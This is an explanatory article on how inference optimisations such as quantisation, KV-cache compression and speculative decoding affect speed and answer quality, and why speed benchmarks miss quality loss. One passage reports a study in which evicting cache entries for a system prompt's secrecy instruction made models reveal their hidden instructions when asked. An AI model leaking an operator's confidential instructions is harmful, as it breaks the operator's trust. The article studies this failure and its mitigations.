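# Quality, latency and cost in optimised language models: what speed benchmarks miss and how to measure it

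## What do throughput and latency benchmarks measure, and what do they leave out?

Inference optimisation makes a trained language model run faster or on less hardware. A large language model has billions of weights, numbers that a computer must read and do arithmetic with for every few letters of text it produces. To reduce the time and hardware this takes, operators store the weights in fewer bits (quantisation), have a smaller model draft text for the full model to check (speculative decoding), compress the model's working memory, or rewrite the software that schedules the work. Some, but not all, of these changes alter the model's output. The optimised model may then fail on questions that the reference model, the unoptimised version run at the precision its developer recommends, answers correctly.

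Engineers usually judge an optimisation by benchmarking throughput, which is how much text a server produces per second, and latency, which is how long each user waits for it. Neither measures the quality of the text, because of how a server works.

### How a server produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

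$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. The lower it is, the more the probability concentrates on the most likely tokens. The server then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities (sampling) or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding, which most software selects when the user sets the temperature to 0). It appends the new token to the text and repeats the computation until the model produces an end-of-sequence token or the reply reaches a length limit.

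The work has two phases, which place very different demands on the hardware. In prefill, the server processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. In decode, it produces the rest one at a time. At every position, the model computes sets of numbers called keys and values. Later tokens need these, so the server stores them in memory as the KV cache instead of recomputing them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *DistServe* that, for a model with 13 billion weights, a single 512-token prompt can use all the arithmetic capacity of an NVIDIA A100 chip. A decode step processes only one new token per request but moves a similar amount of data, so memory speed limits it and most of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

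Batching uses that idle capacity by fetching the weights once and applying them to many users' requests in the same step. Modern servers use continuous (or "in-flight") batching. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) explains that this lets a new request join the batch as soon as another finishes. But the new request's prefill takes much longer than a decode step, and the other requests in the batch have to wait for it.

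### Why fewer bits mean more speed

A model with 7 billion 16-bit (2-byte) weights takes up 14 GB. A chip whose memory delivers 2 TB per second needs 7 ms to read the weights, and it must read them once per decode step. Without speculative decoding, a single user can therefore receive at most about 143 tokens per second, however fast the chip multiplies. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 3.5 GB, the read takes 1.75 ms, and the limit rises to about 571 tokens per second.

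Users in a batch share the weights, but each has their own KV cache. Suppose the model has 32 layers and stores 4,096 key numbers and 4,096 value numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes each. That is about 0.52 MB per token. Thirty-two users with 2,000 tokens each need about 34 GB of cache, more than twice the size of the weights, and the chip rereads it at every step. Many newer models share keys and values between parts of the attention mechanism. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) reports that this shrinks the cache by a factor of 4 to 8. Long prompts quickly offset that saving, which is why there is interest in compressing the cache as well as the weights.

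Real servers fall well short of the ceiling. The research firm SemiAnalysis did the same calculation for GLM-5, a large open-weight model, in an August 2026 piece in its *InferenceX Articles*. At 4 bits, each new token requires about 21 GB of weight traffic, and eight NVIDIA B200 chips together read 64 TB per second, which would allow 3,047 tokens per second for one user. GPUs come nowhere near that speed because they run a model as thousands of small programs (kernels), and starting and synchronising them takes time that using fewer bits doesn't remove. Cutting the bits to a quarter therefore rarely makes a model four times faster. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026), a guide for the networking company ngrok, gives a rule of thumb that quantisation makes a model 4 times smaller and 2 times faster.

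### The measures of speed and cost

Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output. It takes in the wait in the queue, the prefill and the trip across the network. Time per output token is the average delay between tokens after that. NVIDIA's *Metrics*, a documentation page for the company's benchmarking tool AIPerf, gives the formula:

$$\text{time per output token} = \frac{\text{end-to-end latency} - \text{time to first token}}{\text{output tokens} - 1}$$

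A reply of 301 tokens that starts after 0.4 seconds and ends after 6.4 seconds has a time per output token of 20 ms. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), an Internet-Draft and so a work in progress, equates 50 ms per token with about 900 English words a minute. Zhong and colleagues put human reading speed at 250 words a minute. Much of the recent gain in speed therefore hardly helps someone reading a chat reply, though it helps a good deal when a program is waiting for the whole answer.

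Some benchmarking tools include the first token's delay in the average time per token, and others do not. Some servers also send an empty first token, which makes the time to first token look shorter than it is unless the benchmark discards the empty token, as AIPerf does.

Throughput is the number of tokens or requests that the server completes per second across all users. Larger batches raise it because the server does more work each time it reads the weights, but every step takes longer, so each user gets tokens more slowly. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. A throughput figure is therefore of little use without the speed per user at which the server reached it.

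Averages don't show the longest waits, so engineers also report tail percentiles. The P99 latency is the value that 99% of requests stay at or below. Gaikwad recommends measuring at least 1,000 requests before reporting a P99, though only ten of those 1,000 would exceed it. The P99 can get worse while the median improves. When Agrawal and colleagues turned on speculative decoding for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the median time per output token fell by a factor of 1.3 but the P99 rose by a factor of 1.16, because a rejected draft takes time and yields only one token.

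Researchers disagree about normalised latency, which is the total duration of a request divided by the number of tokens in the reply. Agrawal and colleagues consider it misleading when reported alone. In their example, two users both wait 10 seconds in the queue and then receive a token every 20 ms. Normalised latency is 1.02 seconds per token for the user with a 10-token reply and 0.03 for the user with a 1,000-token reply, although both waited equally long for the reply to start. Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, recommend normalised latency because it rises as the queue grows, while time per output token can stay flat. Both observations are correct, which is a reason to report time to first token next to any normalised figure, as Gaikwad's draft in effect requires.

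Goodput combines throughput with latency. Zhong and colleagues define it as the highest request rate per chip at which a set share of requests, say 90%, still meets the latency targets. In their example, a 13-billion-weight model writes short summaries. One A100 running both prefill and decode handled about 1.6 requests per second within the targets. A chip doing only prefill handled 5.6, and one doing only decode handled 10. Two prefill chips and one decode chip would therefore serve 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per chip, about twice the rate of a chip running both phases. Goodput measures only speed. The example command in NVIDIA's *Benchmark Goodput with AIPerf* sets one limit on the time to first token and another on the gap between tokens, so an answer that meets both limits counts in full even if it is wrong.

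Cost per million tokens follows from throughput and the hourly price of the hardware:

$$\text{cost per million tokens} = \frac{\text{price per hour}}{\text{tokens per second} \times 3{,}600} \times 10^6$$

A chip that costs \$3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens per second generates tokens at \$0.83 per million. In *InferenceMAX*, the article that launched SemiAnalysis' benchmark, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) say customers care about this cost per million tokens, and point out that a chip with 1.5 times the throughput at twice the hourly cost is a bad buy. Customers presumably care more about the cost of a correct answer, but the calculation doesn't account for whether answers are correct.

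Throughput and latency benchmarks can be wrong even about speed, sometimes because the program that sends the test requests adds its own delay. Chandrasekar and Kramberger tested several of these programs on a simulator that returns tokens almost instantly, so any latency recorded had to come from the measuring side. At a target of 1,000 requests per second, single-process tools added between 8 ms and 58 seconds, while their own multi-process tool added 0.63 ms. The two work at Google and were comparing rivals with a tool they had built, but ordinary queueing explains the delay, because a single process can record only a limited number of tokens per second and the rest are held in a queue.

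They also report that the same hardware delivered 6,767 tokens per second at temperature 0 and 5,573 at 0.7. They attribute the gap to greedy decoding skipping the less probable branches, but the model computes scores for the whole vocabulary at either temperature. The extra work of sampling, or a difference in the generated text, seems a more likely cause.

### Why a wrong answer takes as long as a right one

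Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Multiplying an $m \times k$ matrix by a $k \times n$ matrix takes about $2mkn$ operations regardless of their values, and the chip runs the same instructions for correct weights and corrupted ones. The time depends mainly on the shape of the matrices and the number format.

In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse give the cleanest evidence that power draw can change while running time stays nearly the same. They multiplied 2,048-by-2,048 matrices on an A100 in four number formats and varied the contents, using random values with different means and spreads, values with nearly identical bits, sorted values, and matrices with many zeros. Within each format, running time was consistent at the microsecond level, but power draw changed by up to 38%.

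That power result also shows when the rule can fail. A chip at its power limit lowers its clock, so the values in a matrix can then slow the computation. Gregersen and colleagues chose a matrix size that avoided this throttling. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that values can affect throughput, and for that reason it uses the same distribution of values when comparing matrix kernels. The paper also measures a second way values affect speed, in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. The values determine which sub-networks receive the tokens, and an uneven load runs more slowly. With the total arithmetic held fixed, median normalised throughput fell from about 96% to 89% as the load became more concentrated. Corrupted weights could therefore raise or lower a speed score by several percent, but nobody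 could tell from that change that the answers were wrong.

Engineers deliberately make use of the fact that speed benchmarks don't measure output quality. The open-source serving program vLLM can fill a model with random weights instead of loading the real ones, and a comment in the code of its *dummy loader* gives the purpose as "accurate performance evaluation". A model with random weights writes gibberish, but its timings are good enough if the model is dense and the hardware isn't near its power limit.

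Benchmarks also fix the input and output lengths, which removes the last effect of content on the results. Normally, a model stops when it has finished its reply, and a damaged model may stop too soon or run on too long, which would show up in the timings. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* documents the usual practice. InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX) covers chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and OpenAI. Its fixed-sequence runs use input and output lengths of 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, 1,000 in and 8,000 out, or 8,000 in and 1,000 out. Its newer scenario, AgentX, replays recorded sessions of coding agents, keeping the recorded lengths, pauses and shared prefixes but replacing the real prompts with synthetic text. The setting `ignore_eos:true` makes the server continue to the requested length even if the model would have stopped earlier. *About InferenceX* advises users not to interpret the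 prompts, since the benchmark "preserves token and cache structure, not semantic content".

Other tools work similarly. The examples in NVIDIA's *Using AIPerf to Benchmark* and *Run benchmarking with trtllm-serve* both ignore the end-of-sequence token so that replies reach the intended length. The second uses random prompts of 1,024 tokens and replies of the same length. vLLM's benchmark command can also ignore the end-of-sequence token, but doesn't by default.

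Fixing the reply length is sound practice for comparing hardware. If one server's model stopped after 200 tokens and another's after 900, the difference in their scores would reflect reply length as well as hardware. Chen and colleagues chose random prompts in 2025 for a similar reason, to keep servers from reusing cached work on repeated text. But a server that produces nonsense of the required length gets the same score as one that answers the question at the same speed. The fixed lengths can also be unrepresentative of real use. In the production records that Agrawal and colleagues analysed, the median reply was 8 tokens for Microsoft Azure's coding traffic and 41 for its conversations.

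Speculative decoding is the one common case where speed depends heavily on the text, because it saves time only when the drafter predicts the text well. Even then, a speed benchmark can't be relied on to expose a broken model, because repetitive text is easy to predict and a model stuck in a loop might well look faster than a healthy one.

In practice, speed benchmarks can miss serious accuracy failures. One server with an 8-bit (FP8) KV cache ran at normal speed but answered 0 of 200 questions correctly. Some speed benchmarks have since added accuracy checks, and SemiAnalysis now stores evaluation samples alongside each run's latency and power readings.

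### What each kind of optimisation promises

How much checking an optimisation needs depends on what it does to the next-token probabilities.

Some optimisations compute the same function faster. Examples include continuous batching, running prefill and decode on separate chips, and the KV cache, which saves the server from repeating earlier work. Given the same tokens, the model should produce the same probabilities in exact arithmetic. But computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a score. If two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to change which one is chosen and everything the model writes after it. These differences should not make answers more or less accurate on average. A programming error in a new kernel could, but comparing the model's probabilities with the reference model's on the same text will usually reveal the error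 and takes little compute.

Speculative decoding changes the computation but preserves the output distribution. The drafter proposes several tokens, the full model checks them in one pass, and a rule for accepting and correcting them restores the full model's own probabilities. *Callo* (2026) states that greedy verification reproduces the full model's choice and that, under sampling, the acceptance rule preserves its distribution. Two sampled runs may give different replies to the same prompt, as two runs of the full model would, so comparing single replies word by word doesn't show whether the distribution is preserved. Chen and colleagues write that multi-token prediction, in which extra modules of the model itself do the drafting, raises throughput with "minimal model quality loss". If the server verifies the drafts exactly, the loss should be zero apart from rounding, so a larger loss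 would mean that it isn't verifying them exactly.

Both of these kinds are lossless in the engineering sense. Quantisation and most cache compression are lossy because they change the numbers the model computes with. This changes the distribution, and no theorem gives the size of the change. The only evidence that the damage is small comes from measurements on particular tasks. Rose's rule of thumb comes with an accuracy loss of 5 to 10%, but that is a vendor's round number not tied to any task, and the true loss for a given model and format may be far smaller or larger.

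Operators usually combine several optimisations, and a lossless method preserves only the output distribution of the model it runs on. Speculative decoding on top of a 4-bit model, for example, reproduces the 4-bit model's errors. Any quality comparison therefore has to be made against the unoptimised reference model.

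## How do quantisation and cache compression change what a model writes?

Quantisation rounds each number in a model to the nearest value in a smaller set. A 16-bit weight can take tens of thousands of values and a 4-bit weight only 16, so nearly every weight changes slightly. These errors pass through the network and change the scores the model uses to pick its next token.

### Rounding with a shared scale

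In the usual integer scheme, a group of weights shares a scale $s$, which is the distance between neighbouring grid points, and a zero point $z$, which is the integer that stands for zero. The server stores an integer $q$ for each weight $w$ and reconstructs an approximate weight $\hat{w}$ from it:

$$q = \text{clip}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right) + z,\; q_{\min},\; q_{\max}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,(q - z)$$

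A signed 4-bit integer runs from −8 to 7. To store the weights 0.12, −0.40, 0.05 and 1.60 in this format, we can set $z$ to 0 and choose the scale so that the largest weight maps to 7, which gives $s = 1.60/7 \approx 0.229$. Dividing the weights by $s$ gives 0.52, −1.75, 0.22 and 7, which round to 1, −2, 0 and 7. The server reconstructs the weights as 0.23, −0.46, 0 and 1.60. The largest weight is unchanged, but 0.12 has almost doubled and 0.05 has become 0.

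The outlier, 1.60, causes most of this error. Without it, the other three weights could share a scale of $0.40/7 \approx 0.057$ and would round to 0.114, −0.40 and 0.057, reducing the largest error from 0.109 to 0.007. Quantisation software therefore gives each small group of weights, commonly 128, its own scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only in its own group. A 16-bit scale and a 4-bit zero point for every 128 weights add about 0.16 bits per weight, so a "4-bit" model often uses about 4.16 bits per weight.

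The zero point helps when the weights aren't centred on zero. The four weights above run from −0.40 to 1.60, so the integers from −8 to −3 go unused. Setting $z$ to −5 makes the grid cover exactly that range, with a scale of $2.00/15 \approx 0.133$. The weight 0.12 then becomes 0.133 instead of 0.23, but 0.05 still becomes 0.

In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) compare quantisation with and without zero points. If rounding errors are spread evenly within a step of size $s$, their variance is $s^2/12$, so a 20% larger step produces 44% more error variance. They also measured the expected acceptance rate, which is the probability mass shared by the original and quantised models' next-token distributions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needed 5.5 bits per weight with zero points and 7.0 without to reach a rate of 0.99. Without zero points,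 quantisation affected average benchmark scores much less than it affected the next-token distributions.

### Reducing the error in the weights

Round-to-nearest applies the formula to each weight separately. It needs no data and works well at 8 bits. At 4 bits and below, most methods use calibration data, a small sample of text run through the model to measure the inputs each layer receives.

GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) introduced in *GPTQ*, allows the individual weights to be wrong as long as the layer's output is nearly right. For a layer with weights $W$ and calibration inputs $X$, it looks for quantised weights that minimise

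$$\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert_2^2$$

It rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to make up for the error. If two inputs usually rise and fall together and rounding has pushed one of their weights up by 0.1, lowering the other by about 0.1 cancels most of the damage. The exact adjustment after rounding weight $w_q$ is

$$\delta = -\frac{w_q - \text{round}(w_q)}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\, H^{-1}_{:,q}, \qquad H = 2XX^{\top}$$

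where $\text{round}(w_q)$ is the nearest grid value and $H$ records how the inputs vary together. Earlier methods searched for the best order in which to round the weights. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order did almost as well, and this shortcut helped them quantise a 175-billion-weight model in about four GPU-hours.

AWQ starts from the fact that a weight's error matters in proportion to the input it multiplies. Suppose the first weight in the example has an input of 10. Its error of 0.109 then shifts the layer's output by 1.09. AWQ would multiply that weight by, say, 2 before rounding and divide its input by 2 to compensate. The weight becomes 0.24, rounds to 0.229 and counts as 0.114 after the compensation, so the error falls to 0.006. The group's scale doesn't change, because 1.60 is still the largest weight. (These numbers flatter the method. On average, doubling a weight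 halves its error.)

In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on OPT-6.7B, an older open model, at 3 bits. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that actually come next. Round-to-nearest raised it from 10.9 to 23.5. Keeping 1% of the channels at 16 bits brought it down to 11.4 when they picked the channels with the largest inputs, but only to 22.4 when they picked those with the largest weights. Doubling the important channels, which avoids mixing number formats, gave 11.9. Multiplying them by 4 was slightly worse, at 12.4, because the enlarged weights began to increase the scale used for the rest of their group.

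These are all post-training methods. Quantisation-aware training instead continues training the model with the rounding in place, so the weights adapt to it. This takes far more compute, and the benefit depends on the number format.

### Activations and 4-bit floating point

Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes for each token. Quantising only the weights saves memory traffic, but the chip still has to expand the weights to 16 bits before multiplying. The server must quantise the activations too if it is to use the faster 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic of recent chips. Activations are harder to quantise than weights because the server has to round them as the model computes them, with no chance to correct the result, and because a few activation channels can be up to 100 times larger than average.

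*SmoothQuant* (2022) moves part of this difficulty into the weights. It divides each activation channel $j$ by a factor $s_j$ and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged:

$$s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a channel whose activations reach 64 and whose weights reach 0.25 gets a factor of 16. Dividing the activations by 16 and multiplying the weights by 16 gives both a maximum of 4. For models with more extreme activations, a larger $\alpha$, such as 0.75, shifts more of the quantisation difficulty to the weights.

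Floating-point formats handle a wide spread of values better than integers because their grid points lie closer together near zero. The common 8-bit version, E4M3, has a sign bit, four exponent bits and three bits of precision, so within its normal range a rounded value is off by at most about 6%. A 4-bit float has only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, so its accuracy depends heavily on the scale. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 values a scale that must be a power of two, which can miss the ideal scale by 40% or more. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 with an E4M3 scale and takes 4.5 bits per value, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

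*Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) compared the formats on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both weights and activations quantised. The table gives the average score on four benchmarks as a percentage of the 16-bit model's score.

| Format | Round-to-nearest | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
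| FP8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| NVFP4 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| INT4, groups of 32 | 92.6 | 94.7 |
| MXFP4 | 87.8 | 93.3 |

At 8 bits, the loss is within noise. At 4 bits, every format loses some quality, and quantising weights and activations contributes about equally. The best method for NVFP4 and MXFP4 was the researchers' own variant of GPTQ, which first rotates each block of values to spread an outlier's size across the block. Rotation alone helped MXFP4 but made round-to-nearest NVFP4 worse, because NVFP4's small blocks already preserve their largest values well. In a separate comparison over several models, quantisation-aware training consistently narrowed the gap for MXFP4 but did very little for NVFP4. Bit width alone is therefore a poor guide to quality. On the same model, the 4-bit loss ranged from 4% to more than 12%, and one rotation method designed for other formats lost 20% on MXFP4.

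### Quantising the KV cache

Unlike quantising the weights, quantising the KV cache introduces more rounding errors as the context grows. The model rereads the cache for every new token, so an error made early in a conversation affects everything after it.

The scale matters here too, because E4M3 can represent values only up to 448 and rounds anything smaller than about 0.001 to zero. With the scale left at 1.0, a cached value of 600 would become 448 and a value of 0.0005 would become zero. If a layer's values never exceed 4.48 on sample text, a scale of 0.01 spreads them over the whole range, and 0.0005 is stored as roughly 0.05. vLLM's documentation page *Quantized KV Cache* recommends calibrating the scales on representative data and suggests starting with 512 samples.

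Many models do well without calibration. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues deliberately left every scale at 1.0. On reasoning benchmarks, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking lost at most 1 to 2 points and Qwen3.5-27B at most 0.7. Llama-3.3-70B kept 97 to 98% of its aggregate score on a retrieval test with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Kimi-K2.5 was the exception, as its scores dropped modestly at every context length. Kübler and colleagues advise calibrating whenever a model shows this consistent drop.

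Task scores can also fail to show the harm done by poor cache scales. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) reports that an uncalibrated FP8 cache moved no task score of a 27-billion-weight model beyond its normal variation. But on 32,000-token texts, the cache raised perplexity by 0.13 for the 16-bit model and by 0.41, about three times as much, for the 4-bit one. Calibrated scales removed 83% of the 4-bit model's increase and changed throughput by no more than 0.4%.

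An FP8 cache can also fail for reasons unrelated to its scales. Kübler and colleagues found that on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, accuracy at retrieving a planted fact from a 128,000-token text fell from 91% to 13%. The attention step adds up one product for every token in the context, and the chip's 8-bit arithmetic lost precision as this sum grew, so a test on short prompts would have missed the fault. Moving partial sums into a more precise register brought accuracy back to 89%.

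Accuracy falls much more when the cache is compressed below 8 bits. Kurtić, Goin and Marques, in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, tested a popular method for storing the cache in 3 or 4 bits. The 4-bit version lowered scores by 1 to 4 points on most benchmarks. With 3-bit keys, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking lost about 20 points on the hardest reasoning tests. On long-context retrieval, a sister model's score fell from 45.8% to 31.2% with both keys and values at 3 bits, mostly at the longest contexts. The versions with 3-bit keys were also slower, because the server had to expand the cache to 16 bits before using it. When memory was scarce, the smaller cache shortened the queue, but an FP8 cache shortened it further.

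Better placement of the scales helps. The same few key channels tend to be large for every token, so *KIVI* (2024) gives each key channel its own scale, while values get a separate scale for each token. This made a 2-bit cache workable on the models of the time. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) found that plain NVFP4 cache compression severely reduces accuracy at long context. The paper's own 4-bit recipe stayed within 0.5 points of a 16-bit cache on average.

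### Deleting cache entries

Eviction also shrinks the cache, by deleting the entries that seem least useful. A quantised cache still holds an approximate record of every token, but eviction removes part of the prompt, and the model's output doesn't show that anything is missing.

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five eviction policies on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. The models still followed some kinds of instruction under heavy eviction but failed to follow others at lower levels. As eviction increased, performance usually dropped sooner on prompts with several instructions than on prompts with one. Which instructions failed depended on both the policy and the model.

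Their clearest case is a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. It began with a command not to reveal the instructions, followed by a task instruction. They evicted only the system prompt's cache entries and then asked the model to reveal the prompt. The model mostly refused when few entries were evicted, but when more were evicted it recited the task instruction, even though it still followed that instruction well on ordinary requests. At very high eviction the model leaked less, but only because it no longer had the text to recite.

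The policies that caused the most leaks kept most of the entries for the task instruction but deleted those for the instruction to keep it secret. When Chen and colleagues put the task instruction first, the model quickly stopped following it. Deleting evenly from both instructions isn't enough, because one policy did so almost perfectly and still performed badly after discarding the wrong words. Protecting hand-picked keywords, or forcing the policy to delete a similar share of entries from each instruction, reduced the leaks with little downside. The two models are small and old by current standards, and larger ones may do better. But the failure comes from which entries the policy deletes, and a model of any size can't attend to entries that are gone.

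### From a rounding error to a different answer

Whatever its source, the error ends up in the scores of the candidate tokens. Suppose the reference model's favourite token has score $z_a$ and another candidate has $z_b$, and quantisation adds errors $\varepsilon_a$ and $\varepsilon_b$. Under greedy decoding, the other candidate overtakes the favourite when

$$\varepsilon_b - \varepsilon_a > z_a - z_b$$

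With greedy decoding, the chosen token changes if a lower-scoring token's error exceeds the top token's error by more than the gap between their scores. If the top two scores are 12.0 and 11.9, errors of −0.03 and +0.08 change the choice, because the new scores are 11.97 and 11.98. If the second score is 7.0, the same errors change nothing. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), which states this condition, found that the error accumulated inside the network was about as large at steps where the token stayed the same as at steps where it changed, but the gap between the top two scores differed by a factor of 150. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) studied differences caused only by arithmetic rounding, without quantisation. Of the 296 replies that diverged, all but one did so where the top two scores were within 0.25 of each other.

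*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) turns the condition into a rate. If each score receives independent, normally distributed noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$P(\text{token changes}) \approx \frac{\rho(0)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the density of gaps near zero, a measure of how often the model is almost undecided. Suppose 2% of positions have a gap below 0.1, so that $\rho(0)$ is about 0.2. Noise of 0.05 then changes about 0.6% of tokens, and halving the noise halves that share. Real quantisation errors are neither independent nor exactly normal, so the formula is better for understanding the trend than for predicting a rate.

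Even rare token changes can alter long replies. If two models agree on 99.9% of tokens and disagreements are independent, the probability that a 5,000-token answer matches throughout is $0.999^{5000} \approx 0.007$, or less than 1%. After the first disagreement, the models are continuing different texts, so the rest of their replies can differ greatly in wording and sometimes in length.

Quantisation can change a model's wording without making its answers worse. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh fed replies written by Qwen3-8B through a 5.70-bit version of the model and recorded which token it would have chosen at each position. This keeps both models on the same text, so one early difference doesn't cause hundreds of later ones. The two agreed on 98.1% of 6,531 tokens, and at that rate a typical reply would diverge within the first hundred tokens. The disagreements were over synonyms, punctuation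 and other matters of style, with no factual errors, although 15 prompts are too few to rule out rare ones. The quantised model's average benchmark score was 99.3% of the original's. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that an unquantised model doesn't always reproduce its own text either, because changing the batch size or the number of GPUs can alter its outputs and even its accuracy.

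The harm from a changed token depends on the token it replaces. At a near tie, the reference model gives the two tokens about the same probability, so choosing the other one should do little harm on average. Larger numerical errors also change tokens that the reference model rated clearly more probable than the alternatives. When Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh removed the zero points from a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, more tokens changed at every confidence level. The increase was greatest, up to threefold, where the original model had been most confident.

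Some tokens also matter more than others. *Precision on Demand* (2026) points out that an error in a number or operator directly changes the answer to a maths problem. A multiple-choice test that allows only a one-letter reply is the extreme case, because any changed token changes the answer. On such a test, the 4-bit Llama model kept 88% of its original accuracy with zero points and 82% without. A model that reasons before answering can sometimes correct an error, but its longer output also gives it many more chances to make one.

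### Why the same bit width hurts some models more

Removing one bit roughly doubles the distance between grid points, which quadruples the variance of the rounding error. Going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies the distance by 17 and the variance by nearly 300. This is why 8-bit versions are usually hard to tell from the original, while below 4 bits, removing one more bit can ruin a model.

Larger models generally lose less quality when compressed. Egiazarian and colleagues report that models with fewer than 8 billion weights lose more at 4 bits, and that large ones can keep 98 to 99% of their score. In the TurboQuant tests, 3-bit caches lowered the score of a 30-billion-weight model by about 20 points, and that of MiniMax-M2.7, which has over 200 billion weights, by up to 8. The model family also matters. Egiazarian and colleagues found that Llama models lost more than Qwen3 models. Helcig, Kurtić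 and Alistarh saw the same difference when they searched for the fewest bits that would keep the output distribution almost unchanged. Qwen3-32B needed 4.98 bits per weight and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B needed 6.55.

Keeping only the average benchmark score within 1% of the original required 3.3 to 4.7 bits, depending on the model. The lowest figure, for Qwen3.5-27B, excludes the layers kept at 16 bits, so the average for the whole model is higher. In all of these versions, the bit width varied by layer. In Qwen3-8B, the layers that produce the keys and values were the most sensitive and got 8 bits, while the large feed-forward layers needed only 4 or 5. Two models with the same average bit width can therefore differ in quality because one uses more bits in its sensitive layers.

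The best grid spacing also changes with the bit width. Helcig, Killian and Alistarh (2026), in *SHq*, compared fixed grids on five models and found none that was best at every width from 2 to 6 bits. At the same 4.5 bits as NVFP4, their adjustable grid reduced the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far the next-token distribution is from the original, by 41 to 67%, but average task accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 0.7 points. A large improvement in fidelity can therefore barely change benchmark scores, and the same is presumably true of a large loss.

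Calibration data affects the damage because GPTQ and AWQ both minimise the layer's error on the calibration inputs, as the formulas in *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) show. Neither method directly limits the error on text unlike the sample. Lin and colleagues, who were promoting AWQ, argue that GPTQ is at greater risk of overfitting because it adjusts individual weights to fit the sample, while AWQ uses only the average size of each input channel. The argument is sound, so a model calibrated on English web text may well lose more quality on code or on another language. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh found that the expected acceptance rate varied by no more than 0.0005 when they repeated their search with different calibration seeds. This suggests that the random draw of samples has little effect on that measure, though task scores can vary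 enough between draws to reverse the ranking of two methods. The result doesn't address the choice of source, so an operator whose users mostly write code should calibrate on code and test on it separately.

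## Is speculative decoding really lossless?

Speculative decoding is lossless as an algorithm. A theorem shows that a server using it produces each possible reply with the same probability as the full model would on its own. But the theorem covers only one rule for accepting drafted tokens, and it assumes exact arithmetic and correct code. Some methods loosen the rule on purpose, all chips round their calculations, and at least two published systems had serious errors in their code.

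### The acceptance rule and its proof

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) present the same rule, developed independently. Let $p(x)$ be the full model's probability for token $x$ at a given position, and $q(x)$ the drafter's. (The second paper swaps the letters.) Each round goes as follows.

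1. The drafter writes $K$ tokens one after another, and the server keeps the distribution $q$ from which it drew each one.
2. The full model reads all $K$ drafts in a single pass and computes its own distribution $p$ at each of those positions and at the one after them.
3. Working from left to right, the server accepts each draft $x$ with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$.
4. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from the positive part of $p - q$, rescaled to sum to 1, and discards the remaining drafts, because the drafter wrote them to follow a token that is no longer there.
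5. If it accepts all $K$ drafts, it draws one extra token from $p$.

A round therefore yields between 1 and $K+1$ tokens. The full model's pass takes little longer than an ordinary decode step, because memory speed limits both and the chip reads the weights once in each.

To see why the output follows $p$, take a single position. Token $x$ can appear in two ways. Either the drafter proposes it and the server accepts it, or the server rejects some draft and draws $x$ as the replacement:

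$$P(x) = q(x)\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) + P(\text{reject}) \cdot \frac{\max(0,\, p(x)-q(x))}{\sum_y \max(0,\, p(y)-q(y))}$$

The first term equals $\min(p(x), q(x))$. The probability of a rejection is whatever the accepted drafts leave over:

$$P(\text{reject}) = 1 - \sum_y \min(p(y), q(y)) = \sum_y \max(0,\, p(y) - q(y))$$

This is the same as the denominator in the second term, so the two cancel and

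$$P(x) = \min(p(x), q(x)) + \max(0,\, p(x) - q(x)) = p(x)$$

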